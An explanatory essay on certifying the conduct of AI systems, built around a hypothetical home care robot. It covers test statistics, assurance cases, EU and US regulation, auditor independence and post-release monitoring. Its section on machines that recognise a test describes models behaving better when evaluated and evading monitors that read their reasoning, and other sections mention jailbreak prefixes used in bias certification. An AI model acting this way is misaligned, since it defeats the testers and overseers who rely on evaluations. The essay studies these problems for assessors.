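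The method measures the known danger well but provides much less information about unknown ones. The 500 clean tests elsewhere only bound the failure rate there at about 0.6%, six times the class A limit. To certify the robot, the assessor would need another reason to believe that failures are concentrated behind the sofa. Setting the weights also requires knowing how common each situation is in real homes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) adds that existing attempts to estimate rare harmful outputs in this way, for example by sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, come with no guarantees of accuracy.

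An assessor can also count earlier evidence by using a Bayesian *prior*, a statement of how likely each error rate seemed before the test. If every rate seemed equally likely, the class A requirement is almost unchanged at 2,994 tests. If tests of a similar earlier version justify treating the robot as if it had already passed 1,000 tests, the assessor needs only about 1,995 more. The result is also easier to interpret, because it means that, given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the robot's error rate is within the limit.

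A maker may choose an optimistic prior. Using a supposedly neutral prior doesn't fully solve this problem, because different neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failure has been seen, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the prior that treats all error rates as equally likely gives an expected error rate of about 1 in 1,000, while Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives about 1 in 2,000. Winkler and his colleagues prefer priors that openly use the available information. For a certificate, the independent assessor should set the prior and publish it before seeing the results.

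*Sequential testing* lets the assessor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For class B, the assessor could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.995/0.99 (about 1.005) after each refusal the robot respects, and halve it after each one it overrides. The assessor certifies the robot if the score reaches 20. A robot at or over the 1% limit has at most a 5% chance of reaching that score, however long the testing continues.

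A flawless robot passes after 595 tests, more than the 299 of the fixed rule. Each error adds about 139 tests but does not end the exam. On average, a robot with a 0.1% error rate passes after about 690 tests, compared with the fixed 1,941 in the most forgiving plan above, and one with a 0.5% error rate passes after about 1,940. The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent and that the robot stays the same throughout. If the maker repairs it after an error, the score must return to 1, and the assessor must count the new attempt as another chance to pass.

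### Statistical certificates for language models

Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models by defining a distribution of prompts, sampling from it and calculating how often the model fails. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of prompts that differ only in the gender or race of the person they mention. The researchers put random text in front of each set, such as meaningless strings or mixtures of *jailbreaks*, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training. For each certificate, they took 50 samples and calculated a 95% confidence range for the probability of unbiased responses.

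On 250 sets about gender and professions, GPT-4's average range was 0.92 to 1.0 with meaningless strings and 0.80 to 0.96 with mixed jailbreaks. Mistral 7B gave unbiased responses every time without added text, so it would have scored perfectly on an ordinary benchmark, but its range with mixed jailbreaks was only 0.22 to 0.42. These models are old, but the contrast shows why a certificate has to name the distribution.

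Fifty samples are enough to expose a bad model but too few to support a strict limit on bias. If none of a model's 50 results is biased, the estimated probability of an unbiased result ranges from about 0.93 to 1.0, so the model could still be biased in up to about 7% of cases. These ranges also depend on what the automatic detector counts as bias, and it matched human judgement only 76% of the time, so a certifier would have to correct for the detector's mistakes.

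It is difficult to specify exactly which prompts these certificates cover. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for doing so. A tester describes possible situations as a network of linked items, such as the vehicles and weather in a traffic scene, and the program draws random combinations and turns them into prompts. The researchers used it to find that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave unsafe driving responses at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. They also found that Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it.

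*BEAVER* (2025) combines sampling with exact calculation. For each prompt, it calculates bounds on the probability that the model breaks a rule, and it counts the prompt as risky if that probability is too high. From 300 prompts per task, the researchers concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the hostile prompts about private data were risky for each of five models. For a single prompt, Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers and add up the model's probabilities of producing them. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, as their harm detector defines it, so this minimum needs no allowance for sampling error.

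All these findings give a lower bound on the failure rate, which can justify denying a certificate but not granting one. Denying a certificate also takes far fewer tests. If the care robot overrides three competent refusals in 80 independent tests, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate exceeds the class B limit.

### When use differs from the tests

A statistical bound holds only for situations drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the care robot overrides 10% of refusals from users with slurred speech and 0.2% of refusals from everyone else. If 5% of the test refusals are slurred, its overall error rate is 0.69%, within the class B limit. If the maker then sells the robot mainly to stroke patients, 30% of refusals might be slurred, which would raise the rate to 3.14% even though the robot has not changed and the statistics were correct. The separate cap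 for each user group would have caught this problem, but those caps cover only groups that someone has already thought of.

Shen measured how badly a bound can fail when the task changes. Shen set a threshold for when each of five small language models could answer school science questions without human help, so that at most 20% of those answers would be wrong. When Shen reused the thresholds on questions designed to exploit common misconceptions, all five models exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Shen describes such a certificate as "void under distribution shift". A larger sample of science questions would not have prevented this, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the error rate on science questions.

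The assessor can narrow the gap by sampling from pilot homes and restricting the operating domain to the kinds of home sampled. Monitoring after release can show whether the mix of users and situations still matches the sample. These measures work for gradual changes, such as an ageing group of users, but not against someone who chooses the inputs.

Suppose one phrase in a million makes the robot ignore a fall. Three thousand random tests would almost certainly miss it, and the average error rate would be tiny. But a relative who wanted to hide neglect and discovered the phrase could use it every day, and the robot would fail every time. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues say that their certificates describe average behaviour, even though some of the sampled text comes from real jailbreaks. To deal with the worst case, the assessor has to hire people to attack the robot, or have engineers block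 the dangerous action with a mechanism that no phrase can affect.

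## Building the case and having it independently assessed

The care robot's maker now has rules, proofs and thousands of test results, but someone still has to explain why they justify selling the robot. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. The maker usually writes it, and an independent assessor then looks for its weaknesses.

### Claims, argument and evidence

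The writer of a case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. Suppose the main claim is that the care robot meets the class A limit of 1 missed call in 1,000. The maker might claim that the detector misses at most 6 unresponsive falls in 10,000, that the rules always require a call once the detector reports such a fall, and that the phone fails at most 3 times in 10,000. The evidence is tests for the detector, a proof for the rules, and network records for the phone.

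The argument is the reasoning that connects these claims to the main one. The robot misses a call only if the detector, the rules or the phone fails, so it misses at most 6 + 0 + 3 = 9 calls in 10,000. This limit holds even if the failures are related. But it assumes that nothing else can prevent a call, and an assessor would soon ask about a flat battery. The assumption would be much harder to notice in a folder of separate test reports.

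Engineers developed the method for safety. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*). Many engineers draw their cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram from the University of York that shows which claims depend on which. The reasons in a case are *defeasible*, meaning new facts can overturn them.

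A case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the case assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They left many hazards unresolved, and the firm acting as independent adviser approved the work anyway. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has suggested that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who set out to prove that it is safe tend to find evidence that it is.

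### The ethics pattern, step by step

Porter and colleagues extend the method from safety to ethics with a template called PRAISE. Its main claim is that using a particular system for a particular purpose in a particular setting will be ethically acceptable. They define this to mean that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". Somebody will object to almost any machine, so only reasonable objections count. The idea comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, especially from T. M. Scanlon.

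The template has four main principles, taken from medical ethics: benefit people, do them no unjustified harm, respect their autonomy and treat them justly. Porter and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area.

The maker begins with a table of the taxis' benefits to each group they affect, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, workers and the city council. For each group, it records the kind of benefit, how likely it is and how much it matters to that group. The maker needs evidence for each entry because, in a line that Porter and colleagues quote from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

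The maker then does the same for harms, which include anxiety, loss of privacy and loss of work as well as collisions. It must show that it has controlled each hazard and will keep it controlled for as long as the service runs. Some risk may remain if it is small, or if the people who bear it also benefit. The remaining risks go into a second table.

A third table covers autonomy. The maker has to show that the taxis do not manipulate or mislead people, and that those affected can give informed consent or have a trustworthy regulator do so for them. People nearby must be able to stop or avoid a taxi that malfunctions. The taxis should also take into account what the people affected would want them to consider. For example, a woman riding alone at night may not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. This last requirement is close to moral competence, for which there is no accepted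 test.

The principle of justice brings the three tables together. Nobody should bear risk from the taxis without getting anything in return, so human taxi drivers who may lose their jobs need some benefit or compensation. People who bear risk for only a minimal benefit also need compensation, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly constrained. Porter and colleagues assume that deploying the taxis would be unacceptable if the maker cannot remove such problems. The maker must also check that the service does not entrench existing inequalities, for example by being hard to use for people with disabilities.

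Finally, a team of specialists and the people affected, or their representatives, discusses the remaining issues. They move back and forth between ethical principles, practical facts and their judgements about the case, and propose changes until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Philosophers call this process *reflective equilibrium*. In the example, the participants might accept the taxis on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and the displaced drivers get retraining.

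Powerful participants could easily dominate such a meeting. Townsend and colleagues recommend the veil of ignorance for disputes about a care robot's rules, but Porter and colleagues doubt that people at this stage can reason as if they did not know who they were. Porter and colleagues would rather have the most vulnerable groups well represented and have an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion on what everyone could accept.

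Transparency supports the other principles. Makers must provide enough information about the machine and their own decisions, and this information must be true, relevant and clear. These criteria come from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation.

The template is valuable because it deals with harms that no test of the machine could reveal, such as a council no longer sending human carers once it has care robots. But Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure many of the quantities involved, such as psychological harm or constraints on autonomy. They also leave open how far the case should extend, for instance whether it should include the miners who dig up the metals for the machine. And a real meeting may never reach an agreement everyone can accept, in which case somebody with authority has to decide.

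The 2022 paper applied the template only to the imaginary taxis. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy now lists a case study as well, and has since published the BIG argument. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes the BIG argument as a way to bring together the whole safety argument for an AI system, both technical and social.

### A short case for the care robot

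Suppose the maker claims that version 3 of the robot is acceptable for helping in the kitchen and responding to falls, in the private homes of adults who live alone with mild impairments. A shortened case might look like this (all the evidence is invented):

| Claim | Evidence | Where an assessor would attack |
|---|---|---|
| Users get help sooner after a fall than they do now | Pilot in 100 homes | The users were volunteers, and hardly any had a serious fall |
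| The robot misses at most 1 in 1,000 calls for unresponsive people | 3,000 staged falls with no missed call | The falls all took place in one furnished flat |
| It overrides at most 1 in 100 competent refusals | 1,941 staged refusals, 9 of them overridden | The total may hide a worse rate for some users |
| Users consent to the camera and can turn it off | Signed forms and a switch | Some users' children signed, and nobody can reach the switch from the floor |
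| Nobody bears risk without benefit | Three public meetings | No visiting carers came |
| Users can find out why the robot called | Written explanations after each call | A language model writes them and may not give the real reason |

An assessor may find nothing wrong with the evidence and still reject the conclusion. For example, the maker may have staged the falls with version 2 and then replaced the language model. The results would be accurate, but they would describe the earlier version. The maker could respond by showing that the new model has no part in detecting falls or calling for help, or by repeating the tests.

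The assessor should also consider how her doubts combine. If she is 95% sure of each of the six claims and her doubts are independent, she should be only about 74% sure that all six are true (0.95^6 = 0.735). A long argument can therefore be weak even if each step looks convincing.

The most serious gap may be that the case includes no claim about what happens to the user's existing care. If the council cancels her daily visit from a carer because she has the robot, the comparison with her present situation in the first row no longer holds, and she may wait longer for help than before. The case also omits visitors, whom the camera films even though the robot does nothing for them. The maker might respond by having the robot turn its camera away unless it has reason to suspect a fall, and then checking how many falls the robot misses as a result.

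### Grant, restrict, require changes or refuse

The assessor can recommend that the certifying body grant the certificate for the version, tasks and homes in the claim. If the evidence supports only part of the claim, the certifying body can restrict the operating domain. Suppose actors with slurred speech made 200 of the 1,941 refusals, and the robot overrode 8 of those 200. That is 4%, four times the class B cap, which applies to each user group separately. The robot overrode 1 of the other 1,741 refusals, so the certifying body could certify it for users without slurred speech.

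This solution has a statistical flaw. If a maker can exclude whatever its robot gets wrong after seeing the results, almost any robot can pass. The assessor should therefore ask for new tests within the smaller domain. A restriction also has to work in practice. A warning in the manual will not stop a son from buying the robot for a mother who has had a stroke. The robot could instead check during setup whether it can understand its user's speech, and leave the fall function off if it cannot. It would have to repeat the check, because her speech may get worse.

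Excluding people with slurred speech also denies them a machine that might help them. The body could instead require a change, such as a wristband with a large "no" button. The maker would then have to test the robot with the wristband, since a user on the floor might press the button by accident.

Refusal is the right decision if the robot breaks an outright ban, for example by telling a user that help is coming when it has called nobody, or if the maker cannot provide enough evidence for any useful domain. The decision letter should state which reason applies, because a maker whose robot lied to a user has a different problem from one that ran too few tests.

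### Products, organisations and professionals

Buyers can easily mistake one kind of certificate for another. A product certificate covers a particular machine, an organisation's certificate covers how a company manages its work, and a professional's certificate is evidence that a person has certain knowledge or skills. A maker could have a certified management system and employ a certified ethics specialist, and still sell a robot that ignores refusals.

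ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for organisations, which Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* (2026) describes as the standard for AI management systems. An auditor examines whether the company has assigned responsibility for its AI and whether it assesses how its systems affect people, keeps records and corrects problems. A company that doesn't do these things is unlikely to produce reliable evidence, but the auditor does not test how the robot responds to someone who has fallen.

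The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* programme is closer to ethics. Its four criteria are transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and it certifies both professionals and AI products. Algorithmic bias is the criterion closest to a machine's conduct, because an assessor might ask whether a robot ignores some users more than others.

Neither scheme directly tests a machine's moral choices. A robot could override every refusal and still satisfy all four IEEE criteria, as long as it did so openly and to everyone equally, someone was accountable for the policy, and it kept users' data private. A body certifying the care robot could accept either certificate as supporting evidence, but would still need tests of what the robot does when someone refuses help.

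### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system. For many systems, the provider may do this itself. Otherwise the work falls to a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated. Springlex (2024) reproduces the original rules on who assesses what. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 8 July 2026, changed some of these rules and postponed the dates. They now work as follows:

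| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as some kinds of face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |
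| AI in machinery | Whoever machinery law requires | Equivalent requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

The care robot's maker would have to find out which product law applies. If it sells the robot as a medical device, the assessment under medical-device law must also cover the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If it sells the robot as machinery, the Act's main high-risk rules no longer apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Machinery law already requires outside assessment for some machines whose safety functions depend on software with self-evolving behaviour. The maker might argue that this rule doesn't cover its robot because the model stops learning before sale.

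A harmonised standard gives providers a presumption of compliance only once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for producing these standards in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the amending law, cites late standards and late national arrangements for assessment as reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

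The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, came out in October 2026. It covers quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other standards were still being developed that month. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made. Her request is relevant to the earlier objection that standards bodies settle moral questions without involving the public.

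The delay affects who may assess a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it follows harmonised standards. The amended Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows this only if the manufacturer also follows harmonised standards or common specifications for all the Act's main technical requirements, such as those on risk, data and accuracy. A quality management standard is not enough, so manufacturers cannot use this option until more standards or specifications appear. But under the Act, a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside body if the product's own law does not require one.

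The amendments also make the EU's AI Office responsible for some assessments before sale. These cover systems that require outside assessment and either run on a general-purpose model from the same company or form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Most regulated products fall outside this power, and most listed uses don't require outside assessment, so it will probably apply mainly to biometric systems. A language-model agent that screens job applicants could still go on sale after only its provider had assessed it.

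None of this is a test of moral conduct, though some of it could support one. The Act covers risks to fundamental rights, and a robot that overrides refusals may well create such a risk. Because Article 9 requires testing against thresholds set in advance, an assessor could hold the maker to its own class B limit. But the Act does not require the maker to set that limit at 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10.

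### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no standard for passing it. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how often it gives them a high score. Employers must publish the resulting ratios and tell candidates about the tool.

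The law sets no minimum ratio, not even the four-fifths rule from federal hiring guidelines. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. It might still face a discrimination claim, which the published figure could support. This gives employers a reason not to publish, and the city's fines start at no more than $500.

*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, measured compliance with the law. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether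 an employer is breaking the law, uses a tool that the law does not cover or uses no tool at all, a situation that Wright and colleagues call null compliance.

The state comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement and published its findings in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters did not reach the right place. Even if the helpline worked, a rejected candidate who does not know that a program scored her would be unlikely to complain.

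These findings concern one city and one kind of tool, but care robots would create similar problems. A confused user may not be able to report that the robot ignored her, so a regulator that waits for complaints will receive few. If makers could decide whether their own robots need a certificate, some would classify theirs as kitchen appliances to avoid certification. A certifying body could avoid part of the problem by keeping a public register of every robot on sale, including those whose makers claim an exemption. The body would also need to set a pass mark, because families are unlikely to know whether 9 errors in 1,941 tests is a good result.

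### Independence, access and competence

A strict standard is of little use if the assessor depends on the company it assesses. Under the AI Act's original rules, a provider that needs a notified body to assess its system can generally choose which one. An assessor known for failing products may therefore lose customers, even if nobody asks it to be lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much an assessor's independence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those working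 under the usual system to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

Judging whether a robot respected a refusal is harder than measuring smoke, so repeated checks would catch fewer dishonest assessments of robots. But the conflict of interest is the same, and a regulator could copy the remedy by assigning the care robot's assessor, collecting the fee from the maker and having a second team score some of the recordings. The EU's new arrangement for the AI Office includes part of this remedy. The Commission selects the notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, but the provider pays the body directly.

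An assessor also needs access. For years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. The company knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the law then in force to make surprise visits or test the devices themselves.

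The AI Act lets notified bodies examine the data behind a system, run their own tests if the provider's are inadequate and, if nothing else is enough, request access to the trained model. The 2026 amendments keep these powers for AI in products such as medical devices. The care robot's assessor should use these powers to test the exact version on sale and to see failed tests as well as successful ones. She also needs the records of abandoned attempts, since a maker that tries ten times can get a poor robot through by luck.

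Hardly anyone has all the skills the work requires. A statistician who notices that 3,000 tests came from one flat may not know how a frightened person with dementia refuses help, and a nurse who knows this may not be able to read a proof. A certifying body will therefore need teams, and must make sure that the members with technical skills do not outvote the others.

Britain has tried to develop a market in such services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) counted more than 524 companies in AI assurance, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI came down. But independent firms, as opposed to companies that check their own systems, made up only a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap identified the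 quality of assessments, a shortage of skills and poor access to information as problems. It proposed a voluntary code of ethics for assurers, work on the skills they need and an £11 million innovation fund.

A voluntary code could improve the work of firms that already want to do well, but it cannot make a company open its records. The roadmap's status is also uncertain, because the government that published it left office in 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement by the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, went further in November that year. It calls for Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, and for stronger testing and human oversight of uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. A care robot in ten thousand homes would probably fit at least one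 of these descriptions.

### Approval before release in the United States

American legislators have focused on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, some of which may be used in products such as the care robot. In December 2026 Congress was considering three major proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a Transformer article from that month, all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Stronger state laws would remain in force.

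Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to certification, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, giving them far better access than an assessor who sees only the finished product. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

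These proposals would allow a model to be blocked for being dangerous, but not for treating people badly in ordinary use. A model that cannot help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon might still talk a confused customer into a more expensive plan. Approval under such a law would therefore not replace an assessment of the care robot's conduct.

The SAFE AI Act also bears on conduct by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the robot's language model generated a baseless accusation of theft against a visiting carer, the carer might have a claim against the model's developer. The robot's user might not, if a court treated her as a customer rather than a third party. Liability could still encourage developers to prevent such errors, but a certifier could not use it to determine before release how often they occur.

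## Checking behaviour after the certificate is issued

A certificate depends on evidence about one version of a machine in the situations that testers sampled. Once thousands of care robots are working in private homes, that evidence starts to go out of date. The maker may change the software, or sell the robot to people with different needs, such as stroke patients.

A robot can start making moral errors without changing its behaviour if the norms change. Suppose that, after a scandal over leaked recordings, the certifying body requires home robots to ask visitors before filming them. A robot that still films visitors without asking, as it did in its tests, now breaks a norm each time.

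### Machines that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Such a change need not involve any intention to deceive, because training may have rewarded careful behaviour in scenes that look like tests. A furnished test flat offers many clues. There is no post on the doormat, the actor's fall looks rehearsed, and the robot has no memory of her from last week.

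OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. An assessor therefore cannot rely on a model's visible reasoning to show whether it has recognised a test. A care robot may use a less capable model, but if it is built on a frontier model, it may also have that model's evaluation awareness.

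Suppose the robot overrides 0.2% of competent refusals when it recognises a test and 3% when it does not. If it recognises 80% of tests, its average error rate in testing is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 3% = 0.76%. That is within the class B limit of 1%, but its users experience a rate of 3%. Running ten times as many tests would only make the estimate of 0.76% more precise.

If a robot can recognise a test, passing shows that it can respect a refusal but is weaker evidence that it will. Failing remains almost as informative, because a robot that errs in front of an examiner is unlikely to do better without one. Assessors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from recordings of real homes. They can also stage some tests unannounced in the homes of users who have agreed, then compare the error rates in tests and in use. A large gap would be a warning that the robot behaves differently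 when tested, though it might also mean that real users are harder to understand than the actors in the tests.

### Simulations that miss something

The staged and simulated falls in the class A tests may leave out whatever makes the robot fail, such as a blanket that slides off the bed and covers the person on the floor.

Developers of automated cars have the same problem, and now have a standard for it, ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October 2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international scheme for judging whether a virtual test environment for these cars is trustworthy. Developers have to show that the environment performs well, that they developed it properly and that they use it appropriately. For a simulated bedroom, the robot's developers might test performance by staging the same 200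 falls in the simulator and in a real room, and comparing the robot's responses. To show that they developed the simulator properly, they might document where the furniture layouts came from. Appropriate use would rule out, for example, citing a simulator checked only in daylight as evidence about falls at night.

The scheme covers both open-loop and closed-loop testing, according to ISO (2026). In an open-loop test the software's responses cannot change the scene, while in a closed-loop test they can. Testing how a care robot handles refusals requires a closed loop, because a recording cannot answer when the robot asks again. The scheme does not assess individual models within the simulator, such as a model of a camera, or how well the car drives. A car that drives badly can therefore fail, or pass by luck, in a good simulator. According to Highways News, the standard can support the evidence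 manufacturers submit under UN Regulation 185 but does not replace that regulation's requirements.

### What the robot should record

Investigators cannot find out why a robot overrode a refusal unless it kept a record. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an *ethical black box*, which would store sensor data and the robot's internal state. For each fall, refusal and interruption, the care robot could record:

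- the time, the software version and its settings
- what the sensors reported, with a short sound clip to compare with what the speech recogniser heard
- which rules applied, and any action that the runtime enforcer blocked
- what the robot did, and when.

IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, helps a certifying body specify how much transparency it wants. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. The body could require a high level for investigators, who need the full record, and a different kind of transparency for the user, who mainly needs to know why the robot did something, such as phoning her daughter.

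A device that permanently records everything in a bedroom would itself wrong the user. The robot could instead overwrite its recordings every few minutes and keep only those around an event it detects. This would erase the falls it failed to notice, so the maker also needs some randomly timed recordings from users who have agreed to them.

### Finding errors that nobody reports

The people a care robot wrongs may be unable to complain. If the robot calls for help after a user has refused it, the call log at least shows the call, but if the robot misses a fall, its log shows nothing unusual. Someone therefore has to compare the log with outside sources, such as ambulance records, carers' notes and regular phone calls to users. When a neighbour finds a user on the floor, the maker should check what the robot recorded in the hours before. People should also review a random sample of recordings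 in which the robot noticed nothing unusual.

The maker needs to count opportunities for error as well as errors. If recorded refusals of help halve after an update, users may have become more willing to accept help, or the robot may have stopped asking them.

### When to raise an alarm

Suppose 500 homes each produce one competent refusal a month. A robot exactly at the class B limit of 1 in 100 would override five of these refusals on average, but chance alone will produce some months with eight and some with two. The certifying body has to choose the number that triggers an investigation:

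| Alarm sounds at | Chance of a false alarm in a month, at the limit | Chance of catching a doubled rate in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 errors | 13% | 78% |
| 10 errors | 3% | 54% |
| 12 errors | Under 1% | 30% |

An alarm at ten looks like a reasonable compromise. Over a year, a robot at the limit would still have nearly a one-in-three chance of setting it off at least once. If the error rate doubled and stayed doubled, the alarm would have about a 90% chance of sounding within three months. By the end of those three months, the robots would have overridden about 30 refusals instead of 15.

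These figures assume that the maker finds every error. If it finds only four in five, the chance of catching a doubled error rate in a month falls from 54% to 28%. With a larger fleet that produces 10,000 refusals a month, an alarm set at 120 errors would also sound falsely in about 3% of months, but it would almost never miss a doubled rate. The body should still watch each user group separately, since a small group's error rate could double without much effect on the total.

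A single missed call should start an investigation, because class A errors are too rare to wait for ten of them. If each home has one unresponsive fall every ten years, the 500 homes would have about 50 a year, and a robot with the highest allowed error rate would have only a 5% chance of missing even one of them.

### Which changes require new tests

Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial. The care robot's certificate could similarly say in advance what each kind of change requires:

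| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New language model, or further training | Repeat the tests for every class of error |
| New or altered rule | Recheck the whole rule set and the proofs, then test the situations it affects |
| New microphone or speech recogniser | Repeat the refusal tests for each user group |
| New kind of user or home | Test there before selling the robot for that use |
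| Any other update | Run a fixed set of tests that covers every norm in the certificate |

The last row is there because developers cannot always tell which norms an update will affect. Releasing each update to a few hundred homes first would also limit the harm if the tests missed something.

A machine can change without being updated, for example when a microphone wears out. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose machines that check whether they are still within the limits of their certificate. The machine carries a *self model*, which describes its parts and how they should behave, and a *safety model*, which contains the assumptions and requirements behind its certificate. Two further models describe its tasks and its dealings with people. Monitors check what is happening against these models and alert the decision-making software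 to any mismatch.

One example is a drone that must send its operator a status report at least once a second. In its self model, the antenna works only if it can both send and receive. When the drone detects damage to the antenna, a monitor reports that the drone may no longer meet this requirement. The decision-making software then checks what still works. If the antenna can still send, the drone can meet the requirement and carry on. Otherwise it looks for another way to report, and in the worst case makes an emergency landing.

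A care robot could do something similar if its microphone started to fail, by telling the user and asking her to confirm each refusal on its screen. Fisher and colleagues expect a machine only to detect when it is leaving its certified limits and keep the problem from getting worse, not to recertify itself. They explain that a sensor that stops sending data is fairly easy to detect, while one that sends wrong data on time is often harder. A machine can detect only what its models describe, so a robot with no model of slurred speech would not detect that it had begun to misunderstand its user.

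### Waymo's crash record

Automated cars provide the fullest evidence of how this works in practice. By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had travelled 271.3 million miles in several American cities without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of about 58), and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury.

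Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of everyone who drives in those areas, while the standard in British law is a careful and competent driver. Waymo does compare its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver before release, but it says nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. The crash-rate comparison also excludes freeways and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo says these results do not establish whether its cars are safe enough. It judges that in the safety case it prepares before each release.

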